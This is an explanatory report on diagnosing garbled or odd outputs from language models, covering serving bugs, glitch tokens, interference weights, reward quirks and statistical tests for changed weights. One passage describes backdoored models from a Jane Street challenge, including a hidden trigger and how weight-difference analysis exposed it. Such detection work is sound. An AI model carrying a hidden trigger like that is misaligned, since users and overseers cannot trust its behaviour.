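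Z.ai uses separate machines for reading prompts and for writing answers. The reading machine computes the keys and values and sends them to the writing machine's cache. If a request ended early, the writing machine could reassign that request's cache space to a new request while the old data was still arriving. The new request then continued from a mixture of its own keys and values and those of the old request. A second bug let the model read parts of the cache before they had finished loading.

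The engineers found that they could detect faulty output using speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens with little computation and the full model checks them. The model accepted unusually few guesses when the cache was wrong and unusually many when the text became repetitive. Z.ai now stops an answer if acceptance is too low or too high. It also makes the writing machine wait for confirmation that no data is still on its way. That reduced the rate of anomalies from over 0.001 per cent to below 0.0003 per cent. Both figures are far below the rate in the load test, presumably because they describe ordinary traffic.

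Cloudflare guards against a related error by tagging each page of cache memory and changing the tag when the page goes to a new request. The server checks the tags before it reads a page and stops the request if they don't match. The checks reduce speed by less than 1 per cent. They should prevent one request from reading another's page, but they might not catch Z.ai's problem, in which old data arrived late in the correct page, and they wouldn't detect a flipped bit.

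### Faults on particular devices

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, the user can try the same file on another device. The Biggish's *iPhone 16 Pro Max Neural Engine produces garbage LLM output* describes how the developer Rafael Costa did this. Language models wrote gibberish on his iPhone 16 Pro Max, even when he asked for 2 + 2, but the same code worked on an iPhone 15 Pro and a MacBook Pro. Some intermediate values were about ten times too large or too small. Costa later got normal results from an iPhone 17 Pro Max and concluded that his first phone was defective. He may be right, but a second iPhone 16 Pro Max would have been a better comparison, because a software bug specific to that type of phone would produce the same pattern.

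The audio model's failure, which occurred only on M1 Macs, is more clearly linked to software because the model had worked on them before a system update. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1* reports that an Apple contact suspected the kernel that computes attention on those chips.

### How long the causes took to find

Obvious failures were usually quicker to diagnose than subtle ones, but a constant fault could also take months to diagnose if its output looked reasonable. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in how vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3. Some of the model's attention layers look back over only a limited stretch of text, and vLLM handled this limit incorrectly. Accuracy on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings fell by nearly 30 per cent. On one arithmetic problem, the model correctly worked out three costs of $15, $3 and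 $2, but then added them as 15 + 15 + 15. The model added them correctly when given the same prompt in another program, although the mistake looks like a weakness in arithmetic.

| Case | Symptom | Where it appeared | Cause | How developers found it, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Nonsense | Certain GPU configurations | Wrong results from kernels | User reports; 7 minutes from first notice to identifying the issue, under 8 hours to normal service |
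| Claude, 2025 | Poor answers | Certain servers, so certain users | Misrouted requests | User reports; 30 days to the main fix |
| Claude, 2025 | Foreign characters, syntax errors | TPU servers, scattered tokens | Wrong setting | User reports; 8 days |
| Claude, 2025 | Most likely token missing | Certain batch sizes and configurations | Compiler bug | User reports and a small test program; about 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
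| Codex, 2025 | Change of language | Under 0.25% of sessions | Constrained-sampling bug | User feedback traced through the system; found in a week-long investigation |
| Kimi K2 on vLLM, 2025 | Missing tool calls | One ability, one serving program | Prompt format and parser | Prompts built by hand; time not reported |
| Gemma 3 on vLLM, 2025 | Plausible wrong answers | One serving program | Misused attention window | Low benchmark scores; months |
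| GLM-5, 2026 | Garbled or repeated text | Heavy load | Cache timing | Simulated load; weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Forgetfulness | Sessions left idle for an hour | Deleted reasoning | User reports; 15 days |
| Audio model on M1 Macs, 2026 | Garbage or crashes | One chip type after an update | Suspected attention kernel | Same file on newer Macs; cause unconfirmed |
| Costa's iPhone | Gibberish | One phone | Suspected hardware defect | Same code on other devices; cause unconfirmed |

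Users noticed most of these faults before the companies' own tests detected them, but users' reports rarely identify a cause. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave some customers incomplete or malformed replies for about 10.5 hours in August 2026, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). Almost every fault in the table would fit that description.

### Did damaged weights cause any of these failures?

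The confirmed causes in the table were all faults in routing, prompts, caches, kernels or token selection, not corrupted stored weights. Costa's phone is the least certain case, because a damaged copy of the model file could also have produced wrong intermediate values.

In a wider survey, Gu and colleagues classified 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang that had degraded the output without an error message. About 31 per cent were in the serving framework, 26 per cent in the code or settings for a particular model and 25 per cent in kernels, while 19 per cent were problems of numerical precision. There was no category for damaged weights. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a larger study of five serving programs, in which over 35 per cent of 929 bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong outputs or hangs.

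However, this evidence is biased toward software bugs over corrupted weights. Developers report bugs to the makers of serving programs, but someone with a damaged file will probably just download it again. Companies can only publish the causes they identify, and an operator who restarts a misbehaving server reloads its weights, which removes any corruption in memory along with the evidence.

A sudden start helps to rule out learned behaviour. Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number, so a problem that begins on a particular day is unlikely to come from training. But memory corruption can also begin suddenly. If one of 1,000 copies of a model had a damaged weight, about 0.1 per cent of requests would go to it. Anthropic's routing error affected eight times that share in its first weeks, and the company had not yet found it.

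## Which odd outputs look like corruption but are not?

A model may be unable to repeat one word, or may keep using the same odd word, even though its weights haven't changed since training. The best-studied examples are glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model can't handle, often because they rarely appeared in its training data.

### Strings that a model could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident. They sorted the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looked for the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", where they had expected typical members of each cluster. Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

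ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182" and "guiActiveUn" as "reception". A GPT-3 model answered some of these requests with insults and others with claims that it couldn't hear.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. That left 374 problem tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird". The others were often pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

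Some tokens produced different answers between runs at temperature zero. The researchers guessed that the model had no clear preference between several next tokens, so tiny rounding differences decided the result. If so, a permanent gap in training caused intermittent errors that a user could easily mistake for a hardware fault.

In the comments under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. OpenAI probably included those comments in the text used to build the tokenizer, so the usernames became tokens, but filtered most of those comments out of the text used to train the models. The readers couldn't check this against OpenAI's data. One of them noticed that ChatGPT sometimes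 treated the usernames as numbers, which suggests that the model was trained on a few of the comments.

### How a row misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string common in the tokenizer's data therefore gets its own token, even if it rarely appears in the model's training data.

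The token's input row receives a gradient only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, the row keeps its random starting values, unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies an unused row by (1 − ηλ). If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the row shrinks to about 5 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps.

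Output rows behave differently because the model uses all of them at every step. The gradient of the loss for output row u_k is

(p_k − y_k) · h

where p_k is the token's predicted probability, *h* is the model's final vector, and y_k is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, y_k is always 0, so a step of plain gradient descent changes the row by −η · p_k · h. This moves the rows of all absent tokens in much the same direction, away from the average *h*, and makes the model very unlikely to write any of them.

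The rows of absent tokens can therefore become very similar in both tables, and a model can't distinguish tokens whose input rows are nearly identical. This may be why the GPT-3 model, when asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", once answered "SpaceEngineers", another of the strange strings.

### Finding under-trained rows

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used these traces to search for glitch tokens automatically. They first analysed the tokenizer, then ranked its tokens by signs of under-training in the weights, and finally prompted the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a vocabulary. In OLMo, a model with public training data, the signs in the weights matched how rarely a token occurred in that data.

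Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, found a glitch token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by analysing only the output matrix, without running the model. The token, a Chinese string numbered 137606, was already well known, so finding it is a useful check of the method but doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise.

Glitch tokens still occur. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Tang, Qi and colleagues also tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The table shows how many tokens failed in five of the models.

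| Model | Vocabulary | Can't repeat | Repeats but can't spell | Repeats and spells but miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6,822 | 5,745 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 4,822 | 3,418 |

Across the ten models, between 7 and 10 per cent of tokens failed the repetition test alone. Tang and colleagues counted any token that a model didn't reproduce exactly, which would include fragments like "bsite", whereas Land and Bartolo looked for signs of under-training in the weights before they prompted the model. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that under-training has become ten times as common since 2024. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the larger one failed on 28 per cent fewer tokens over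 the three tests, so many failures depend on the model's general ability as well as on the token.

### The same text in different tokens

Tang and colleagues repaired most of these failures without changing any weights. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, and had software substitute it before the prompt reached the model. This fixed 85 per cent of the glitch tokens on average. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, although it correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library. With the substitution, it described "fortawesome" correctly too.

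A simpler repair, deleting the tokenizer rules that produce the glitch tokens, did more harm than good. It fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but caused 10 and 6 per cent of the normal tokens to fail. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces and failed the tests. A small tokenizer change can therefore cause new errors on particular words without changing the weights.

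Substituting other tokens shows that the model can process the text and that the problem lies with one token, either in its row or in how later layers respond to it. This test can't distinguish an under-trained row from a corrupted one, because avoiding the row would help in both cases. A resemblance to the rows of other unused tokens is better evidence of under-training, since random corruption would be unlikely to produce it. If the row is under-trained, the developer's original checkpoint should also contain the same row.

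Glitch tokens are the closest real match to the suspicion that part of a model's weights went "unprocessed". Training largely passed over the rows of tokens absent from the training data, and their input rows may hold little more than their starting values. Nothing went wrong after training, so converting or downloading the model again would not help. The singer's name in MiniMax's M2 is a different case, because the model had learned that token before post-training damaged its output row.

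### Letters the model doesn't receive

An undamaged model can also explain a word but miscount its letters, because it receives tokens rather than letters and has to learn from other text which letters each token contains. Qwen3.8-27B could repeat 12,567 tokens that it couldn't spell or whose characters it miscounted.

Again, the same weights often gave correct answers when the text was split differently, which is evidence that tokens are a large part of the cause, though not all of it. If the only problem were that tokens hide letters, splitting every failed token into single characters should have fixed nearly all of them. In the three models where Tang and colleagues tried this, it fixed only 48 to 54 per cent, while their chosen splits fixed 85 to 89 per cent. Models seldom see ordinary words written as long strings of separate letters, so splitting them this way may cause other difficulties.

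### Connections that training leaves behind

Some odd connections inside a network also look like damage. Anthropic's researchers call them interference weights. They arise because features overlap in superposition.

An interference weight isn't normally a single number in the checkpoint. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study "virtual weights", which describe how strongly one feature directly affects another through all the matrices between them. Their simplest network squeezes a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

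x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. In the main example, 100 features share 20 dimensions, so 2,000 stored weights determine 10,000 virtual ones.

The earlier example, without *b*, has three features spaced evenly around a circle. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, which is correct, and −0.5 to each of the others, which is interference. If only the first feature is present, the result before ReLU is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns it into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are present, the result is (0.5, 0.5, −1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features come out at half strength. In the 100-feature network, each feature is present 2 per cent of the time. If features occur independently, a particular pair appears together in only one input in 2,500, so this error adds little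 to the loss that training minimises.

Olah and colleagues give two main definitions of interference. One is the difference between the observed virtual weight and the ideal weight that the network is trying to represent. The other depends on the loss:

ΔL_ij = (loss without U_ij) − (loss with U_ij)

If ΔL_ij is zero or negative, the connection is irrelevant or harmful and counts as interference. The two definitions can give different results because a useful connection may still be somewhat stronger or weaker than ideal.

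When the researchers retrained the toy network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like an informal lab meeting talk.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this connection has on the prediction makes the prediction worse. The effect is seldom large, because the attention and feed-forward parts of the model outweigh it.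 The connection has about a thousandth as much influence on the output as the most influential connections from "IN".

Someone who read that connection from the weights could well mistake it for corruption. Turner and colleagues found useful and harmful virtual weights at every size, so size is generally a poor guide to usefulness. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, while the connections with the greatest effect were overwhelmingly useful. This makes sense, since the pressure to correct a connection during training is strong if it often changes the output and weak if it rarely does.

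The evidence from a full-sized model is much weaker. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers saw many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

An interference weight could in principle cause a localised error if the parts of the network that normally outweigh it were weak in some rare context, though neither note reports an example in a deployed model. Such an error would also be harder to repair than a flipped bit, which can be restored to its correct value. Because a virtual weight is a product of whole matrices, there is no equivalent way to remove just one by editing the stored weights, as Turner and colleagues point out.

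### An emoji that doesn't exist

In 2025, users found that GPT-5 gave erratic answers when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes answers that strung together horses, unicorns and sea creatures and repeatedly contradicted themselves. No seahorse emoji exists, so these answers don't point to a broken output token, although they look as if they do. According to duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), which quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, a formal proposal for one was rejected in 2018. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, and models may have learned the mistake from them or inferred that one exists from the many other sea animals with emoji.

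According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model builds a final vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No output row matches that combination, so a similar emoji gets the highest score. The model then processes the wrong emoji as part of its own answer and generates text to correct it.

Vogel investigated this with the logit lens, as she describes on her website, vgel. The logit lens multiplies the vector from an earlier layer by the output matrix to show which tokens score highest at that point. Even without this analysis, corruption is an unlikely cause, because Claude had similar trouble. Claude and GPT-5 have different weights, and a damaged file at one company wouldn't affect the other's model.

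### Goblins from a reward

A damaged output row could make a model insert one word into unrelated answers, and OpenAI's models developed a habit that looked similar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Responses with this personality therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as responses without it. OpenAI then examined reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model's answers receive scores and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy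 style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread through shared training, and that it may have grown when the company used the model's own answers as training examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused words. A fault in one output row would not explain why the model overused the names of so many creatures, or why the habit was so much stronger with one personality.

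This is good evidence, although OpenAI doesn't report a comparison between two models trained identically except for the reward. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress goblins.

### Names that a filter blocked

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had written and showed an error message. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

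The symptom resembles M2's failure with the singer's name, but a language model only adds tokens and can't delete text from the user's screen, so something outside the network must have stopped the answer. Willison also notes that the names worked normally through OpenAI's programming interface and failed only in the ChatGPT apps. OpenAI then confirmed that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and fixed it.

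The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names continued to trigger the error after that. Some of these blocks may have been deliberate. Several of the people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had invented claims about in 2023.

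## How can tests separate a fault from learned behaviour?

The basic method is to change one thing at a time, such as the chip, the program or the file, and see whether the error goes away. An error that remains after every change is probably in the original weights, either because the model learned it or because something damaged the weights during training. The table lists the tests roughly in order of how much work they take.

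| Test | If the error stays, or the two match | If the error goes, or the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt at temperature zero | A constant cause: weights, conversion, settings or training | Rounding, routing, server load or an intermittent chip fault |
| Compare the file's checksum with the publisher's | The download is intact | A damaged file, or a different version of it |
| Run the same file on other hardware | The first chip and its memory are probably sound | A fault in that chip, its memory or its kernels |
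| Run the original weights in a trusted program at higher precision | Learned behaviour, or damage already in the original weights | Conversion, quantisation or serving software |
| Compare activations layer by layer | A fault after the last layer compared, such as in token selection | A fault in or just before the first layer that differs |
| Try earlier checkpoints and sibling models | Training data, the tokenizer or a general weakness | Something that happened between the two checkpoints, or that affects only this model |

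### Repeats and checksums

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens, but a few good answers don't rule out a hardware fault. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that ByteDance's engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, and the cause was a defective GPU. A software bug would be more likely to cause a spike at the same step in every run.

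Repeating the prompt at a temperature just above zero is also useful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found that many hosted models seem to behave differently at exactly zero than at very low temperatures, perhaps because providers treat zero as a special case.

A checksum is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, so even one flipped bit changes it. If it matches the published checksum, the file on disk is the one the publisher released. A match can't reveal damage that happened before the publisher calculated the checksum, and it doesn't cover the copy in the GPU's memory. If a faulty chip altered the weights during training, the damaged checkpoint will still match its checksum, and the error will recur in every rerun on healthy machines.

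### Files that matched their source and still failed

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 model files from the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of the files each solved at most six of 164 programming problems, although versions of the same models with more bits per weight worked. The answers looked like the output of corrupted files, and one answer was mostly the word "program" repeated.

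Patodiya ran five of the seven files on a second type of chip, where they failed again. Patodiya then rebuilt each file from the original weights with the same conversion settings and compared every block of weights. All five matched, so none was corrupted. They failed because their weights had been rounded to two or three bits. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a version of the same rounding that took account of typical activations raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 problems at three of the four compression levels. A smaller model from the same family, with 1.5 billion weights, still worked after the plain rounding.

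The study also shows how comparisons can mislead. Its first version compared the failing files with files from another distributor, which used the better rounding, and wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective. A later check read the blocks in file order, so it reported every rebuild as different when only the order differed. One failing file was available under two unrelated names, so someone looking for an independent copy might have tested the same file twice.

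A perplexity test would have flagged all five files, since their perplexity was 27 to 5,700 times that of the unquantised models. But the test can't distinguish a corrupted file from a badly rounded one.

### Finding the first layer that differs

Rerunning the model with 32-bit arithmetic in a trusted program gives a reference nearly free of rounding error. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a run with only harmless numerical errors should stay within a stable, predictable distance of a full-precision calculation, while a different model or coarse quantisation takes it much further away. Both runs must process the same text, so the tester feeds the suspect run's answer into the reference model, which can process all of it in one pass.

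Let a_ℓ be the suspect run's vector after layer ℓ and r_ℓ the reference run's. Their relative difference is

d_ℓ = ‖a_ℓ − r_ℓ‖ / ‖r_ℓ‖

Rounding normally makes d_ℓ change gradually from layer to layer, while a fault can make it jump. Suppose two healthy runs differ by 0.2 per cent after layer 13 and 0.3 per cent after layer 14. If the suspect run differs from the reference by 0.2 per cent after layer 13 but 9 per cent after layer 14, the fault is probably in layer 14. The tester can then compare the steps inside that layer.

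*MemVanta* (2026) lists tokenizer mismatches, position-encoding errors, normalisation mistakes and quantisation bugs among the faults that such comparisons can identify. Each should leave a different trace. A tokenizer mismatch changes the token numbers before the first layer. A wrong position encoding leaves the first token's vector correct but makes later ones wrong. A normalisation mistake affects every position.

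The overall difference can hide a narrow fault. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 equal-sized entries is wrong by its full size, d_ℓ is only 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. The tester should therefore also check the largest difference in any single entry.

Any comparison that allows for rounding can miss real faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) injected faults into the epilogue, the last stage of a matrix multiplication, which typically rescales and stores the results. Its checks missed four of the five kinds of fault in all 4,704 trials, even at a severity that corrupted every output value. But when the fault was in the calculation's inputs, comparing those inputs directly found it in all 1,176 trials, including 192 where the output had not changed. Tests should therefore compare stored weights exactly wherever possible and allow a tolerance only for activations.

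### How many requests are enough?

If a fault strikes a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. With *p* = 0.008, the formula gives 373 requests.

The requests must be independent. Anthropic's routing was sticky, so 373 messages in one conversation might all have gone to the same healthy server. The tester must also recognise the fault. If only 30 per cent of affected answers are visibly wrong, *p* falls to 0.0024 and the number of requests needed rises to 1,247. Even 1,000 requests without an error are consistent with a fault rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

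Detecting a fault from an average score takes far more data. In the earlier example, the routing error lowered the average by only 0.24 points. If the model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, the tester would need about 340,000 questions for each of the two systems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Random prompts are also a poor way to study an error that depends on the input. If a name occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester would need about three million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. A tester who already knows the name can put it in every prompt.

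### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

Someone who uses a model through another company's service can't inspect its weights or activations. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing its answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. The tester sends both models the same prompts many times. For each pair of answers to a prompt, *k* is the number of positions at which their tokens match. The test statistic is

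D = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two hosted answers) − 2 × (average k between one of each)

For example, suppose each answer is a single token. The reference model answers "Paris" 90 per cent of the time and "Lyon" 10 per cent, while the hosted model answers "Paris" 60 per cent of the time and "Lyon" 40 per cent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two hosted answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.58. D is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. For identical models, D averages zero. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often D is at least as large.

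With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4 per cent of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had much less success with the same test. For smaller quantised models, the detection rate stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to the 5 per cent that false alarms alone would produce. The paper also found large differences between services that ran the same model, so different serving software can cause a false alarm.

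*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each hosted answer among many from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test typically takes 100 local answers per prompt and still can't reliably detect 8-bit weights.

Log-probabilities contain more information than text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 290 altered versions of five models, their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks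 would cost about 14 cents a year. Over four months the method flagged 37 suspected changes in 189 hosted models, but no provider confirmed any of them, and the method can't distinguish new software from new weights. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach returned log-probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' test needs only the model's output text, because it uses prompts for which two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one token appears. If the tokens are equally likely, three repeats will show only one of them a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so the test combines five prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for Gao and colleagues' test at the same cost. Over 23 days it detected changes in 8 of 53 hosted models, and one of these changes matched a provider's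 notice that it had replaced the model. A harmless kernel change could presumably also trigger an alarm, because near-ties are so sensitive.

If the weights are public, the tester can instead rerun the hosted model's answers on a trusted copy and compare the tokens. When both runs use the same random numbers, as in Karvonen and colleagues' method, over 98 per cent of tokens normally match. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. If the host also sends a compressed copy of its activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But switching between two sound serving programs changed the results about as much as an 8-bit cache would, so the tester has to decide how much difference to accept.

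Most of these methods measure an average difference, so they too can miss an occasional fault. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek's own service and six other hosts of its model. DeepSeek's service passed a test of 600 one-token answers, and all six other hosts failed. The researchers also measured how far each of 20 long answers deviated from the reference. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest extreme deviation. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on a difficult science test. Failing one of these comparison tests shows that the outputs differ on those prompts, but not why they differ or whether they are worse.

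### What the difference between two checkpoints can show

Anyone who has both checkpoints can subtract one from the other, which requires no prompts. For each matrix, the difference is ΔW = W_later − W_earlier. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simple patterns, each with an output direction *u*, an input direction *v* and a strength σ, called a singular value:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

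The rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength. A ROME edit has rank one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and memory, adds the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is low by design, for example eight. Full fine-tuning usually produces many patterns.

Low rank doesn't rule out corruption, because a single corrupted weight also gives a difference of rank one. The two look quite different entry by entry:

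| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted weight, row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One corrupted weight, row 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Rank-one edit, row 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Rank-one edit, row 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

In the edit, the second row is three times the first, so the small changes are coordinated. Scattered extreme changes suggest corruption, especially if each new value differs from the old one by exactly one bit. If the same values appear in different places, a conversion error is more likely. Quantisation moves each weight by at most about half a step.

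*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* examines models that the trading firm Jane Street published with hidden behaviours, challenging the public to find what triggered them. In the smallest model, only the feed-forward matrices differed from the original, and one singular value dominated the difference, which suggested a very targeted change. Multiplying the difference by about five made the model start reciting the digits of the golden ratio. The trigger was a request for the digits of pi.

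The three large models were harder to analyse. Only their attention matrices had changed, and no single pattern stood out as clearly. The author worked out one model's behaviour from tokens that matched its strongest patterns, but did not work out the behaviour of the other two. Comparing the large models' activations had revealed little, probably because the prompts did not trigger the hidden behaviour. Likewise, a layer-by-layer comparison won't find a localised fault unless the prompt uses the faulty weights.

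Damage from a faulty chip during training would be hard to see in ΔW. As the AdamW example showed, even an enormous wrong gradient moves a weight by only a few times the learning rate per step, so the change looks much like ordinary training. Finding the damage requires repeating the training.

### Replaying the training

ByteDance uses a system called SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues presented at OSDI in 2026, to find defective GPUs. Ordinary stress tests miss most of these GPUs because many faults appear only with a particular kernel or number format and certain input values. The researchers examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in bf16 and float16 and failed only in other formats, so a test limited to 16-bit multiplication would have missed the faults.

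A replay is useful only if healthy machines produce identical bits. ByteDance fixes the random numbers, uses kernels that always add in the same order, and fixes how the GPUs combine their results over the network. Without that last step, a change in network conditions can alter the order of addition. These measures changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent, far less than the slowdowns reported for repeatable output in serving.

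After a warning sign such as a spike in the loss, SDCHunter divides the GPUs into two halves and runs both from the same checkpoint on the same training data. It compares short codes calculated from the values that pass between groups of layers. If the codes differ and it isn't clear which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to find out. This test takes fewer than 100 training steps, and training can resume without the suspect machines within an hour. A second replay then compares the suspect machines with healthy ones layer by layer, finds the first value that differs and traces it to a GPU.

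SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs. It detected 91 per cent of injected faults, compared with 33 per cent for the best method based on training statistics. It also detected every confirmed defective GPU in real training data, but this is weaker evidence because the confirmed cases seem to be largely ones it had found itself. Since it starts only after a visible problem, it won't find a fault that alters the weights without causing one. Closer monitoring doesn't always help either. When the researchers recorded much more detail on two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

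Only the developer has the data and checkpoints to replay the training on healthy machines, which could show whether faulty hardware caused a localised error. If the replay reproduces the released weights bit for bit, a faulty chip almost certainly did not cause the error. If the weights differ, the developer still has to check whether the replayed model makes the same mistake.

### One imagined failure

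Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on eight identical servers whose graphics cards lack error-correcting memory. Customers report that the model sometimes replaces the name of one medicine with a similar name. The correct name is a single token.

The engineers send a failing prompt 23 times at temperature zero. If one server in eight is faulty, that many independent requests have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. Three of the requests fail. The engineers then send the prompt directly to each server 20 times. One server fails every time and the others never do, which makes training, the prompt format and the shared model file unlikely causes. The checksum of the file on the faulty server is also correct, which leaves its memory, its chip and its settings as possible causes.

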